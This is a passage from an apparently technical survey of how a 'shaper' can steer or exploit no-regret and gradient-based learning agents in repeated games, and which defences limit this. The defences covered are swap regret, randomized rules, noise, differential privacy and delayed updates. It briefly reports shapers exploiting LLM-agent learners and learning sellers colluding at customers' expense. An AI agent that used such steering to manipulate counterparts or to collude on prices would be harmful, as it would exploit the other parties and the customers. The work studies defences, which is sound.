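Once the shaper switches to Bottom, Mid is the learner's best reply in every remaining round. But Mid's total fell by 5,000 points in the first half and takes the whole second half to recover. Meanwhile the learner plays Right, and the shaper collects 2 points a round for nearly 5,000 rounds. Even if the shaper loses about 200 points at the start, before Left is clearly ahead, it earns about 9,700 points overall, or 0.97 a round.

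Deng and colleagues stress that the same strategy works against any mean-based learner, so the shaper does not need to know the learner's algorithm, its step size or the outcomes of its random draws. If γ were ten times larger in this game, Top-then-Bottom would still earn the shaper at least 0.78 a round.

A learner with a γ of 0.0001 is far more decisive than the usual algorithms over 10,000 rounds. Multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.01 is more typical. Against this learner, Left's lead never exceeds 50 points in the first half, so its probability rises only to 62%, and the shaper loses about 4,400 points. In the second half, the shaper gains about 9,500 because Mid is still far behind. Overall, the shaper averages about 0.51 points a round. In a game of a million rounds, with the step size reduced to 0.001, it averages about 0.85.

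The learner's random draws typically change the shaper's total of about 5,100 points by only around 80 in either direction. Secret head starts don't help much either. With the settings in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, each would average about 140 points in a game of this size. That is enough to hide whether the learner prefers Left or Right in the first half, but far too little to make up for Mid's loss of 5,000 points.

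Deng and colleagues also show how to look for such strategies in other games. They treat the learner's totals as a position on a map, divided into regions according to which action is ahead. Each move by the shaper pushes the position in a known direction. The shaper needs a route that keeps the position, for as much of the time as possible, in regions where the learner's action suits the shaper.

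### Is the exploited learner worse off?

The learner in this example loses almost nothing. The very decisive learner earns about 50 points from Left in the first half, loses about 50 before it switches to Right, and then earns 0 a round. Durmann and Kleber prove that a mean-based learner in this game loses at most T × (1.5√γ + 2γ) points, which is 152 points in 10,000 rounds. The best fixed action would have earned 0, so the learner has almost no regret.

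They conclude that mean-based learners are more predictable than other no-regret learners, but that predictability doesn't necessarily harm them. It can even help, much as announcing a strategy in advance can help a player.

However, having no regret is weak evidence that the learner wasn't harmed. In nearly 5,000 rounds, it played Right when Mid would have scored one point more each time, so its swap regret is about 4,950 points. Durmann and Kleber say that mean-based learning seems incompatible with some stronger notions of regret.

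The learner could not have collected those 4,950 points, because a shaper that expected it to switch to Mid would not have kept playing Bottom. It is fairer to compare the learner's earnings with what it would earn if the shaper could get no more than its Stackelberg value. The shaper can earn 0 by always playing Top, which gives the learner 0.01 a round, or by mixing Top and Bottom equally, which gives the learner 0. So in this game, the learner loses at most about 0.01 a round by being mean-based, while the shaper gains nearly a full point.

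An auction can be much worse for the learner. Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.5 each round and can bid either 0 or 1. For the first 5,000 rounds, the seller gives the item away to anyone who bids 1, and the buyer gains 2,500 points. The seller then starts charging 1. The buyer now loses 0.5 a round, but the total payoff from bidding 1 is still positive, so a mean-based buyer keeps bidding 1 until that total reaches zero 5,000 rounds later, when the game ends. The seller collects 5,000 points, which is everything the item was worth to the buyer over the game.

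A seller that knew the buyer's value could have earned nearly as much by charging just under 0.5 in every round. The method matters more when the seller doesn't know the value. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* proves that a seller can extract nearly the full value from a mean-based buyer by offering more possible bids, whatever the distribution of the buyer's values. For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is 0.5, which on average earns the seller 0.25 a round and leaves the buyer 0.125. Against a mean-based buyer, the seller can get close to 0.5 a round and leave the buyer almost nothing. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

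In other markets the learner earns more than it would under ordinary competition, at the customers' expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied two sellers competing on price. One uses a no-regret algorithm, and the other chooses its prices to earn as much as it can in response. Both earn a substantial share of what a monopolist would. Numerical evidence suggests that customers pay at least about 74% of the monopoly price, whereas competition should drive the price down to the cost of production.

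Whether a learner is harmed therefore depends on the game, but a developer usually has to choose an algorithm before knowing which games the agent will play. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) compares algorithms across all possible shapers. It shows that some other algorithm does at least as well as multiplicative weights in the long run against every shaper, and better by a fixed amount per round against at least one. No algorithm improves on a no-swap-regret algorithm in this way. Durmann and Kleber are right that mean-based learners are often unharmed, but this result is a good reason to choose something else.

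### Protections that need no secrecy

A no-swap-regret learner limits the shaper to its Stackelberg value even if the shaper knows the learner's algorithm. The proof by Deng and colleagues has three steps:

1. Sort the rounds by which action the learner played, and work out the shaper's average mix of moves in each group.
2. Because the learner has almost no swap regret, its action in nearly every group must be a best reply to the shaper's mix in that group. Otherwise, swapping that action for a better one would have gained a lot.
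3. If the learner's action is a best reply, the shaper's average in that group cannot exceed the Stackelberg value, since the shaper could have announced that same mix and received the same reply.

In the Top-and-Bottom game, the shaper's total can't be more than twice the learner's swap regret. The shaper can gain points only when the learner plays Right, and in those rounds it gains 2 with Bottom and loses 2 with Top. If the learner had played Mid in those rounds instead, it would have gained 1 point each time the shaper played Bottom and lost 1 each time it played Top. The shaper's total from those rounds is therefore twice what the learner would have gained by swapping Right for Mid, which is at most its swap regret. If an algorithm keeps swap regret below 500 points over 10,000 rounds, the shaper averages at most 0.1 points a round, however it plays.

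A developer can build a no-swap-regret learner from any no-regret algorithm, as Blum and Mansour showed in 2005. Their method runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy learns what the learner should have done when it played that action.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* also shows that all no-swap-regret algorithms are strategically equivalent in the long run. A shaper that knows which one a learner uses can achieve the same long-run results against any of them. A developer who chooses this kind of learner therefore gains little in the long run by hiding the exact algorithm.

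The limit still lets a shaper earn up to its Stackelberg value, though, and that value can be high. In the pricing game, prices stay near the monopoly level even if the learning seller has no swap regret. Brown and colleagues also found that a shaper can learn its Stackelberg strategy faster against a no-swap-regret learner.

In constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, any no-regret learner has the same protection. The learner earns almost as much as its best fixed action would have earned, and the shaper gets only the rest. On average, that is no more than the shaper could guarantee itself by announcing its best strategy.

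Randomizing greatly reduces how much a shaper can win in these games. In matching pennies, a shaper that knows a learner uses fictitious play can win every round, earning 10,000 points over 10,000 rounds. If the learner instead uses multiplicative weights with a well-chosen step size, the regret bound in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* limits the shaper to about 330 points. Ahmadi and colleagues measured large gains from deception in zero-sum games, but their learner used fictitious play, which lacks this protection.

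A skilled shaper can still gain from the learner, but only by a limited amount. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), the shaper's total gain above the value of a zero-sum game cannot exceed the learner's regret. The paper also describes strategies that force a gain proportional to 1/η or ηT, whichever is larger, where η is the learner's step size and T is the number of rounds. With a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, both are 100 points, ignoring constants that depend on the game. That is about 0.01 points a round, and with a suitable step size the average shrinks as the game gets longer.

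A no-regret learner with only two actions has the same protection, because it automatically has no swap regret. Apart from always playing one action, the only swap is to exchange the two throughout, and the gain from that equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second.

The naive gradient learners that M-FOS exploited in the prisoner's dilemma lack this protection, because they choose among strategies for the whole repeated game and have no regret guarantee.

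### Perfect exploitation is hard, but good exploitation can be easy

Ordinary no-regret learners may also be protected because shapers can't work out how to exploit them. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal sequence of moves against multiplicative weights unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. In the worst games, an efficient shaper falls short of the best possible payoff by at least a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts.

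The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every road has a length of 1 or 2. Each of the shaper's actions corresponds to a road, and steering the learner as well as possible means finding a nearly shortest tour of the cities. The number of actions in these games grows with the number of rounds.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) extends the result to any mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough, and to shapers that can play mixed strategies. In its games, the shaper has to prepare an option before it can profit from it. Some options conflict, and if the shaper prepares conflicting ones, the learner has extra actions that limit the shaper's profit. The shaper therefore has to find a large set of options without conflicts, which is a well-known hard problem.

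The hardness result of Ahmadi and colleagues for fictitious play holds even in zero-sum games, but these games are much easier for the shaper against no-regret learners. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, the shaper only has to play its best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round. Its total payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret, although it has little to gain in these games.

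These results give a developer little protection, because a shaper can do well without playing optimally. The Top-then-Bottom strategy switches once and earns nearly a point a round more than the Stackelberg value. A shaper that knows the payoffs can also easily compute the Stackelberg strategy itself by linear programming. Assos and colleagues list auctions, contracts and persuasion as settings where researchers already have efficient, near-optimal strategies.

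Small games are also easy to solve exactly. The exact method of Ahmadi and colleagues works against any count-based learner, including multiplicative weights with a fixed step size. It takes on the order of k² × n × T^k steps, where k is the shaper's number of actions, n is the learner's, and T is the number of rounds. For the Top-and-Bottom game with 10,000 rounds, that is about 1.2 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. If the shaper had ten actions, the method would need more than 10⁴² steps, which is infeasible.

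The hardness results all assume that the shaper already knows the learning rule, so they are not an argument for keeping it secret. Even where the difficulty is real, publishing the rule would not remove whatever protection that difficulty offers.

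## Does choosing the learning rule at random, in secret, help?

An agent can randomly choose its step size, its memory length or a whole algorithm from a list, and keep the choice secret. A shaper that knows the probabilities but not the choice can still pick the plan that does best on average across the possible rules. It loses little by not knowing the choice if the same plan works well against most of them.

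### Random step sizes

To first order, as explained earlier, a random step size η affects the shaper only through its mean, provided the draw doesn't depend on the shaper's play. In the notation used for the LOLA method of Foerster and colleagues, the shaper's expected return after the learner's next update is

S + (mean of η) · (∂L/∂y) · (∂S/∂y)

A learner that chooses between step sizes of 0.01 and 0.03 by coin toss therefore gives the shaper the same incentive as one with a fixed step size of 0.02. In the small prisoner's dilemma used earlier, tit-for-tat needed 20 updates at a step size of 0.02 to make the learner cooperate 90% of the time. If the learner tosses the coin once at the start, this takes 40 updates at 0.01 or 14 at 0.03, and the shaper plays tit-for-tat in both cases.

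*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) avoids the small-step approximation and calculates the return after the opponent's full step. A shaper facing a random step size could do this for each possible value and average the results. The next term in the expansion shows what would change:

½ · (mean² + variance of η) · (∂L/∂y)² · (∂²S/∂y²)

The variance matters only if the shaper's return is curved. In the small prisoner's dilemma, the return is linear in the learner's probability of cooperating, so the variance makes no difference until that probability reaches 0 or 1. If the return curves upwards, higher variance gives the shaper more reason to steer the learner. If it curves downwards, the variance acts as a penalty that grows with the square of the learner's gradient, so steering hard becomes risky.

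For example, suppose the shaper wants to move the learner's policy by a distance d, and its loss is the square of the distance that remains. If the shaper creates a gradient g, the learner moves by ηg, where η is the random step size. Let v be the variance of η divided by the square of its mean. The shaper's best gradient is then 1/(1 + v) times as large as it would be if the step size were fixed at that mean, and its average loss is v/(1 + v) times d². If the standard deviation of η equals its mean, v is 1, so the best gradient is half as large and the average loss is half of d².

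Choosing the learning rule at random, in secret, slows the shaper down but doesn't stop it. If the learner redraws η before every update and the shaper can see where the policy has moved, ten pushes cut the squared distance to the target to about a thousandth of its original value, on average. If the learner draws η only once, the shaper can calculate it from the policy's first move and reach the target with its second push.

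A random step size also slows the learner's own progress. If the learner's payoff falls with the square of its distance from its best policy, a fixed step of the right size reaches that policy in one update. A random step with v = 1 leaves half of the squared distance on average after each update, even with the best mean step size.

### Steering agents with random step sizes

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) tested steering against agents of this kind. Two agents played a stag hunt, where hunting the stag together gives the highest reward but hunting it alone gives none. A mediator could add to the agents' rewards over 500 updates. The agents redrew their step sizes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, replacing negative draws with zero. The mediator knew that the mean was either 0.7 or 1.0, but not which.

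The table shows how often the agents finished very close to the best outcome, and the mediator's average total payment.

| Mediator's strategy | True mean 0.7 | True mean 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for a mean of 0.7 | 99%, paying 10.6 | 100%, paying 8.2 |
| Trained for a mean of 1.0 | 13%, paying 7.6 | 100%, paying 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs about the mean | 87%, paying 10.5 | 99%, paying 6.1 |

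When the mediator had trained for the correct mean, the random draws hardly affected its success. It did much worse when it assumed too high a mean, because its payments were too small to move the slower agents. The mediator could avoid this by always using the stronger strategy, which succeeded in both cases but cost 46% more than necessary with the faster agents. Updating its beliefs reduced the extra cost to 9% but caused more failures with the slower agents.

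A secret mean therefore protected the agents more than secret draws around a known mean. But the mediator could see the agents' exact policies and was paying them rather than playing against them, so these figures don't show how much a hostile shaper would gain.

### A lottery between two rules

A shaper may need to treat different algorithms differently, so a secret choice between them could make shaping harder. Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before the game, it secretly chooses either tit-for-tat, with probability 60%, or always cooperating, with probability 40%. The shaper knows these odds.

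If the shaper knew which opponent it faced, it would always defect against the unconditional cooperator and score 0. Against tit-for-tat, it would cooperate until the last round and then defect, scoring −99. Its average would be −59.4.

A shaper that doesn't know which rule was drawn can defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2. If the learner cooperates in round 2, the shaper defects from then on. If the learner defects, the shaper cooperates until the last round. This plan averages −60.4, so keeping the draw secret lowers the shaper's score by one point over 100 rounds.

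| How the learner chooses | Shaper's average total | Learner's average total |
|---|---|---|
| Draws once, and the shaper knows the result | −59.4 | −181.2 |
| Draws once in secret | −60.4 | −181.0 |
| Redraws in secret every round | −99 | −102 |
| Always uses tit-for-tat, publicly | −99 | −102 |

Redrawing the rule every round works far better in this game. After the shaper defects, the learner has a 60% chance of defecting in the next round, however much the shaper has seen. If the shaper always defected, it would average −1.2 a round after the first, so it does better to cooperate until the end. But this protection comes from the learner's average response, which the developer could publish. The learner would do just as well with public tit-for-tat.

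In other cases, choosing the rule at random gives no extra protection, even before the shaper has seen a move. For example, the Top-then-Bottom strategy works against any mean-based algorithm the learner might draw.

### Kuhn's theorem

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can replace any secret lottery over complete plans with a single rule that randomizes at each move. Perfect recall means remembering everything the player has observed and its own past moves. As *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains, each possible outcome has the same probability under the rule as under the lottery, whatever strategies the other players use.

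For a lottery over learning rules, the replacement works as follows:

1. Start with each rule's weight equal to its probability in the lottery.
2. After each move, multiply each rule's weight by the probability that this rule gave to the move, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Choose the next move by averaging the rules' move probabilities, using the current weights.

In the two-rule example, the replacement cooperates until the shaper first defects. It then privately picks at random how to play from then on, with a 60% chance of tit-for-tat and a 40% chance of always cooperating. A shaper that has read this rule still averages at most −60.4, the same as against the secret lottery.

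So a secret lottery with known odds offers no protection that a published, randomized rule could not also offer. The published rule also has less to leak, because it has not yet made its future draws, whereas a spy who discovers the lottery's result before the game knows which rule the learner will use throughout. The probabilities in step 3 also match the forecasts of a Bayesian observer who knows the odds, and the earlier log N bound limits that observer's total error.

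*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) studies a learner that commits to an algorithm, which the opponent knows and responds to optimally. The learner knows its own payoffs but only the probabilities of the opponent's possible payoffs. If the learner must use a no-regret algorithm, the paper shows how to construct the best one efficiently. Without that restriction, the learner can get as close as desired to the best result, and can do so efficiently if either the game or the number of possible opponents is small. A developer could use this approach to look for a good rule without relying on secrecy.

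*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that, in general, perfect recall is necessary for randomizing along the way to be as powerful as a lottery. Suppose a player draws once between always playing Heads and always playing Tails. It will never play both, but a player with no memory that tosses a coin every round usually will, because it cannot remember its first toss and repeat it. A learner that discards its history may therefore gain something from a lottery, but the developer could get the same effect by giving it more memory.

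The theorem also assumes that the shaper knows the odds. If it does not, it faces the broader problem of an unknown rule.

Hiding the draw can even harm the learner. In strategic classification, people change their visible features to get a better decision, as a loan applicant might. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that the learner can make its average regret shrink to zero if people see which classifier it has drawn before they respond. If they don't see it, the learner's total regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. These people respond to the current decision, though, and are not trying to shape future learning.

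### Drawing once or redrawing

If a learner draws its rule at random only once, the shaper has time to identify the rule. Huang and colleagues show that the number of tests a mediator needs to do this grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, provided the mediator can always find a payment that separates the candidates' responses by some minimum amount.

Another experiment tested agents that were harder to identify. Ten agents each had one of three hidden types, giving 59,049 combinations. Two of the types reduced their step size when payments rose above a threshold, which made the agents slower to steer and could earn them more money. Small payments could not reveal these types, because all the agents behaved alike below the thresholds. A mediator trained to explore identified nearly all of the agents' types within 30 updates, while one that explored randomly took more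 than 300.

How often the learner draws its rule also matters when a shaper can practise on copies. If every copy of a product shares one draw, the shaper can identify the rule on one account and use the result on another. If each new copy makes its own draw, the shaper has to identify the rule again each time. But a shaper that trains on many fresh copies, as M-FOS does, will learn a plan suited to the average draw.

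If the agent redraws its learning rule during the game, the shaper can't learn a rule that will stay in use. But the agent's average response becomes regular, so a shaper can measure it over many rounds and treat it as a single rule, as the mediator did with the changing step sizes.

How much random redrawing harms learning depends on what the agent redraws. A gradient learner loses accuracy when its step size varies widely. Switching between no-regret algorithms can be harmless if the learner sees what every action would have earned, because each algorithm can still learn from the full history. The learner's expected regret is then the average of the algorithms' regrets, so it remains no-regret. This argument no longer applies if the learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose, because each algorithm then gets less information to learn from.

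### When random bits run out

In a game of pure conflict, a single secret draw soon stops protecting the learner. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, studied a player with a limited supply of random bits (fair coin tosses). The player needs n bits to play perfectly for n rounds. If it has only b bits, an opponent that knows its strategy and has unlimited computing power can win at least n − b points on average.

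The opponent lists every possible sequence of the player's b random bits, works out what the player would do with each, and discards those that don't match the moves so far. It then bets on the move that most of the remaining sequences predict. If they split evenly, the opponent has only a 50% chance of winning the round, but the player's move eliminates half of them, which gives the opponent one bit of information. If they all agree, the opponent is certain to win. Budinich and Fortnow prove that in every round the opponent's expected points and the bits it learns add up to at least one. Since it can learn at most b bits in total, its expected score over n rounds is at least n − b points.

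Choosing secretly among 1,024 deterministic learning rules takes ten bits. In 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, this choice would protect the learner for the equivalent of about ten rounds, and the opponent would win at least 990 points on average.

Most software stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of pseudorandom numbers. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to check them all, so the opponent would win at least 968 of the 1,000 points. With a 128-bit seed, the theoretical minimum is 872, but checking every seed is infeasible. The generator must also resist attacks faster than checking every seed, so the developer needs a cryptographic one.

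Budinich and Fortnow show that, when both players have limited computing power, a short random seed is enough for nearly perfect play if and only if one-way functions exist. Under a stronger assumption, a number of random bits proportional to log n is enough if the player can compute for longer than its opponent. A learner could not rely on this second result against a shaper with more computing power.

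Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended these results to other games. In any two-player zero-sum game where equilibrium requires randomizing, the number of random bits needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can gain from a player that uses far fewer bits. Their proof guarantees only a small gain, and they leave open how much an efficient opponent could win.

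### Unpredictable moves in mixed-motive games

Tossing a fair coin every round is enough to protect a learner in matching pennies, but it would be a mistake in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper would always defect and earn −1 a round on average, while the learner would earn −2.5, less than the −2 it could guarantee itself by always defecting.

Players in some mixed-motive games need hardly any randomness. Hubáček and colleagues describe a version of matching pennies with two extra actions, Cooperate and Punish. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3, and a player that deviates can gain at most 3 more in that round. In one equilibrium, both players cooperate until the last round, when each tosses a coin to choose Heads or Tails. If either player deviates earlier, the other punishes it for the rest of the game, which lowers the deviator's payoff by at least 3. Each player needs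 only one random bit, however long the game lasts.

This does not hold for every non-zero-sum game. Hubáček and colleagues also give one in which each player needs a new random bit every round, because no equilibrium of the single-round game gives either player a higher payoff than its opponent could hold it to, so neither has anything to lose from being punished. Where players do have a better outcome to lose, a player can protect itself by making its response to deviation predictable.

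## Do noisy, delayed or differentially private updates limit steering?

Adding random noise to a learner's updates does little to stop an opponent from shaping it unless the noise is strong enough to stop the learner from learning. Delay and differential privacy can work better because both limit what an opponent can gain from a single move. They work best when the learner has many opponents or when each opponent cares mainly about the near future.

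### Adding noise to each update

Private noise with a mean of zero doesn't change the learner's average response, so to first order a shaper has as much reason to steer as before.

Very strong noise does matter, because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. In the small prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the learner's probability of cooperating rises by 0.02 per update against tit-for-tat and falls by 0.02 against constant defection. Suppose each update instead moves this probability by 0.1, with a 60% chance of following the gradient's direction. If a step would take the probability past 0 or 1, the learner leaves it unchanged. Away from those limits, the average change is still 0.02 in the gradient's direction. Steps of 0.5 with a 52% chance of following the gradient give the same average. The table shows where each learner ends up in the long run.

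| Learner's updates | Average cooperation against tit-for-tat | Average cooperation against constant defection | Learner's loss per round against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady steps of 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Steps of 0.1, right 60% of the time | 81% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Steps of 0.5, right 52% of the time | 53% | 47% | 0.47 |

With the strongest noise, the shaper has little influence, but the learner cooperates almost half the time with an opponent that always defects. A player that always defected would be even harder to steer and would lose nothing to that opponent.

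No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a shaper against a learner that deliberately adds noise to its updates. The nearest robustness test, in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, varied the learners' starting policies but not their learning rule, and the shapers exploited every learner. M-FOS provides some indirect evidence because it exploited PPO learners in the Coin Game, and their updates were already noisy because they estimated gradients from sampled play.

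### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a standard for protecting people whose data a program uses. It limits how much changing one input can alter the probabilities of the program's outputs. For a learner in a game, the inputs can be the opponent's moves and the outputs can be the learner's moves.

The usual definition appears in Li and Ye (2026), in *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses*. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two input sequences S and S′ that differ in one round, and any set O of possible outputs,

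Pr[A(S) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) in O] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is zero in the pure form of the definition. The guarantee also has to hold against opponents that react to what the learner does, because a shaper does this. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (Asi, Raman and Saha, 2025) uses a version of the definition that requires this.

If ε is 0.1, one changed move can multiply the probability of any later outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. A 40% chance could rise to at most about 44%. The same limit applies to complicated outcomes, such as the learner cooperating in all of the next hundred rounds.

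But the limits multiply with each changed move, so they become too loose to protect the agent. Fifty changed moves could raise a probability by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, which would take an outcome from 0.5% to 74%.

The factor of 148 is a ceiling, so fifty moves may have a smaller effect. However, a shaper can steer a learner that meets a privacy standard in every round. Li and Ye note that each choice made by multiplicative weights is 2η-private if losses lie between 0 and 1. In the Top-and-Bottom game described earlier, the learner's payoffs run from −1 to 1, which doubles the figure to 4η. With a step size of 0.01, changing one move can alter the probability of any one later choice by at most about 4%. The shaper still averaged about 0.51 points a round above its Stackelberg value over 10,000 rounds.

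A step size of 0.001 makes each choice 0.004-private and cuts the shaper's average over 10,000 rounds to about 0.06, but over a million rounds the shaper averages about 0.85 against the same learner. Stronger privacy here slows steering but doesn't prevent it if the shaper can keep playing for long enough.

If a developer chose an ε small enough to cover a counterpart's moves over the whole game, the learner could hardly learn. With T rounds and ε = 1/T, changing every one of the counterpart's moves would alter the probability of anything the learner does by a factor of at most e (about 2.72). Suppose the learner wins a round of matching pennies by matching its opponent's coin. If it plays Heads 10% of the time against an opponent that always plays Tails, it can play Heads at most 27% of the time against one that always plays Heads. Although these are the two simplest opponents it could meet,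 it must do badly against at least one of them.

With a larger ε, the learner may still be no-regret, but a shaper that knows the payoffs can get close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner.

### Many counterparts or one

Differential privacy is much more useful when each counterpart supplies only a little of the learner's data. Suppose a pricing agent learns from 10,000 purchases with ε = 0.01 per purchase, and each of 1,000 customers makes ten of them. One customer who changes all ten purchases can change the probability of any later price by a factor of at most about 1.105. If one customer makes all 10,000 purchases, the factor is e^100, which is too large to limit steering. A customer who opens 50 accounts and makes ten purchases through each controls 500 purchases, and the factor is again 148. Privacy therefore requires limits on the number of accounts a customer can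 open, as do the defences against shapers that practise on copies.

The same calculation bounds how much a player can gain by manipulation. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a change that multiplies every probability by at most e^ε can raise a player's expected payoff by at most e^ε − 1. With ε = 0.1, that is about 0.105. McSherry and Talwar applied this idea to auctions in 2007 and showed that bidders in a differentially private auction have little to gain by lying.

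*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) extended it to repeated games in which players see only noisy signals of each other's actions. If the signals are private enough with respect to each player's action, every equilibrium for a fixed discount factor consists of approximate equilibria of the single-round game. Players can't make their future play depend enough on another player's action to reward or punish that action, which rules out extortion but also reciprocity.

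Pai and colleagues argue that such signals arise naturally in large games, where no single player has much effect on anyone else. They also point out that in some games no signal can be this private, because a player's payoff depends too much on another's action. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, for example, a learner can tell from its own payoff whether its counterpart cooperated, so it would have to discount its own experience to make its play private.

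### Making false reports unprofitable

Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, used privacy to remove the incentive to steer. Their learner is a planner that chooses a rule in each round, such as a price, using what people reported in earlier rounds. People who return for later rounds may lie to influence the planner's later choices. For example, buyers may bid low at first so that the seller's algorithm lowers its price.

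In each round, the planner draws one of two options:

- With probability 1 − λ, it uses the rule recommended by Hedge, another name for multiplicative weights.
- With probability λ, it uses a "commitment mechanism", which makes any lie costly straight away.

In one example, a government decides each day where to put mobile clinics. The commitment mechanism puts one clinic at a random point and the others at a neighbouring point, then sends each resident to whichever location is closer to the address they reported. A resident who lied may have to travel further.

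With payoffs between −1 and 1, if each recommendation is ε-private, a lie can raise the liar's expected payoff by at most 4ε in each later round. The lie immediately costs at least λβ on average, where β is the smallest expected loss from lying under the commitment mechanism. Telling the truth is therefore best if

λβ ≥ 4εα

where α measures how far ahead people look. It is at most the number of rounds in which any one person appears, and it is smaller if they discount the future heavily.

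Each recommendation only has to be private on its own, a weaker condition than privacy for the whole sequence. Huh and Kandasamy show that this is enough by working backwards. They show that in the last round in which a person lies, telling the truth would have been at least as good, then repeat the argument for the previous lie until none are left.

The proof assumes that everyone else tells the truth, that reports come from a discrete set, and that α grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The planner's regret is then at most on the order of

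(log of the number of rules + 1/β) × √(αT)

If people look 100 rounds ahead, the square root is ten times as large as it would be if α were 1. A weak penalty can be far worse for the planner. If the clinics and residents occupy a line divided into tenths, β is only 0.01. With α = 100 and a million rounds, the settings in the theorem make λ equal to 1, so the planner uses the commitment mechanism every time and never acts on what it has learned. The game would have to last about 26 billion rounds for λ to fall to 10%. Huh and Kandasamy chose these settings for a general proof, so a planner could probably do better in a particular case.

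The method fails against a single patient counterpart. Huh and Kandasamy consider a seller facing one buyer who is present in every round and values all rounds equally. If the seller uses posted prices and truth-telling is always the buyer's best strategy, the seller's regret can be T/4 or more.

Comparing two possible buyers shows why. One values the item at 1/2 in each of the T rounds, and the other values it at 1. Let R be the seller's total revenue from the first buyer. A fixed price of 1/2 would have earned T/2, so the seller's regret is T/2 − R. The second buyer could imitate the first and buy only at prices of 1/2 or less, for a profit of at least R. To keep this buyer truthful, the seller must leave it at least that much profit, so the seller earns at most T − R. A fixed price of 1 would have earned T, so the seller's regret against this buyer is at least R. Since R and T/2 − R add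 up to T/2, the seller's regret is at least T/4 against one of the two buyers.

### Delaying the learner's response

A learner can also discourage manipulation by waiting before it acts on what it sees. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that moves first in each round, such as a seller setting a price. The counterpart knows the learner's algorithm and replies after seeing each move. It values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is less than 1.

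The learner uses only replies that are at least D rounds old, so a misleading reply has no effect until D rounds later. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the counterpart could gain from then on is worth at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

The counterpart will therefore never give up more than this amount now in order to mislead the learner. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the learner can keep the amount below a chosen tolerance by setting

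D = H · ln(H / tolerance)

rounded up, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many rounds ahead the counterpart looks. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the learner must wait 922 rounds. That is about 15 hours if the two interact once a minute, or two and a half years if they interact once a day. The delay falls to 70 rounds for γ = 0.9 and rises to 11,513 for γ = 0.999.

The simplest way to add a delay is to run D copies of the algorithm in rotation, each learning only from its own rounds, but this can multiply the regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues keep regret lower by working in batches. For example, a seller facing a buyer whose value never changes tests a price in the middle of the range where that value could lie. The seller uses the buyer's response to cut the range by a quarter, with some margin for a misleading reply. While waiting to run the next test, the seller charges a price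 low enough that the buyer should accept. The seller loses less revenue in these waiting rounds as the range shrinks.

The table gives their regret bounds for four problems, with example values for γ = 0.99, a million rounds, ten targets and ten features. The values omit constants and any logarithms not shown.

| Learner's problem | Regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to a buyer with a fixed value | log T + H log H | 475 |
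| Sell to a buyer whose value varies at random | √T + H | 1,100 |
| Defend n targets against an attacker | n(log T + H) | 1,140 |
| Classify people who can adjust their d features | H^(1/4) × √d × T^(3/4) | 316,000 |

In the first three problems, the average regret is about 0.001 a round or less, so a long delay can add little regret when the game lasts much longer than the counterpart looks ahead. In the fourth, it is about 0.32 a round. For pricing and target defence, the learner doesn't need to know γ because it can run several copies with different delays, though this adds some regret.

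Delaying updates postpones a shaper's influence but doesn't reduce it. A shaper that values all rounds equally can wait 922 rounds for its reward, and one trained on its total return over a long trial, such as M-FOS, has a strong incentive to do so. But even a patient shaper gains nothing by misleading the learner if it will leave before the delay ends. Delay is therefore useful against impatient shapers and in short encounters.

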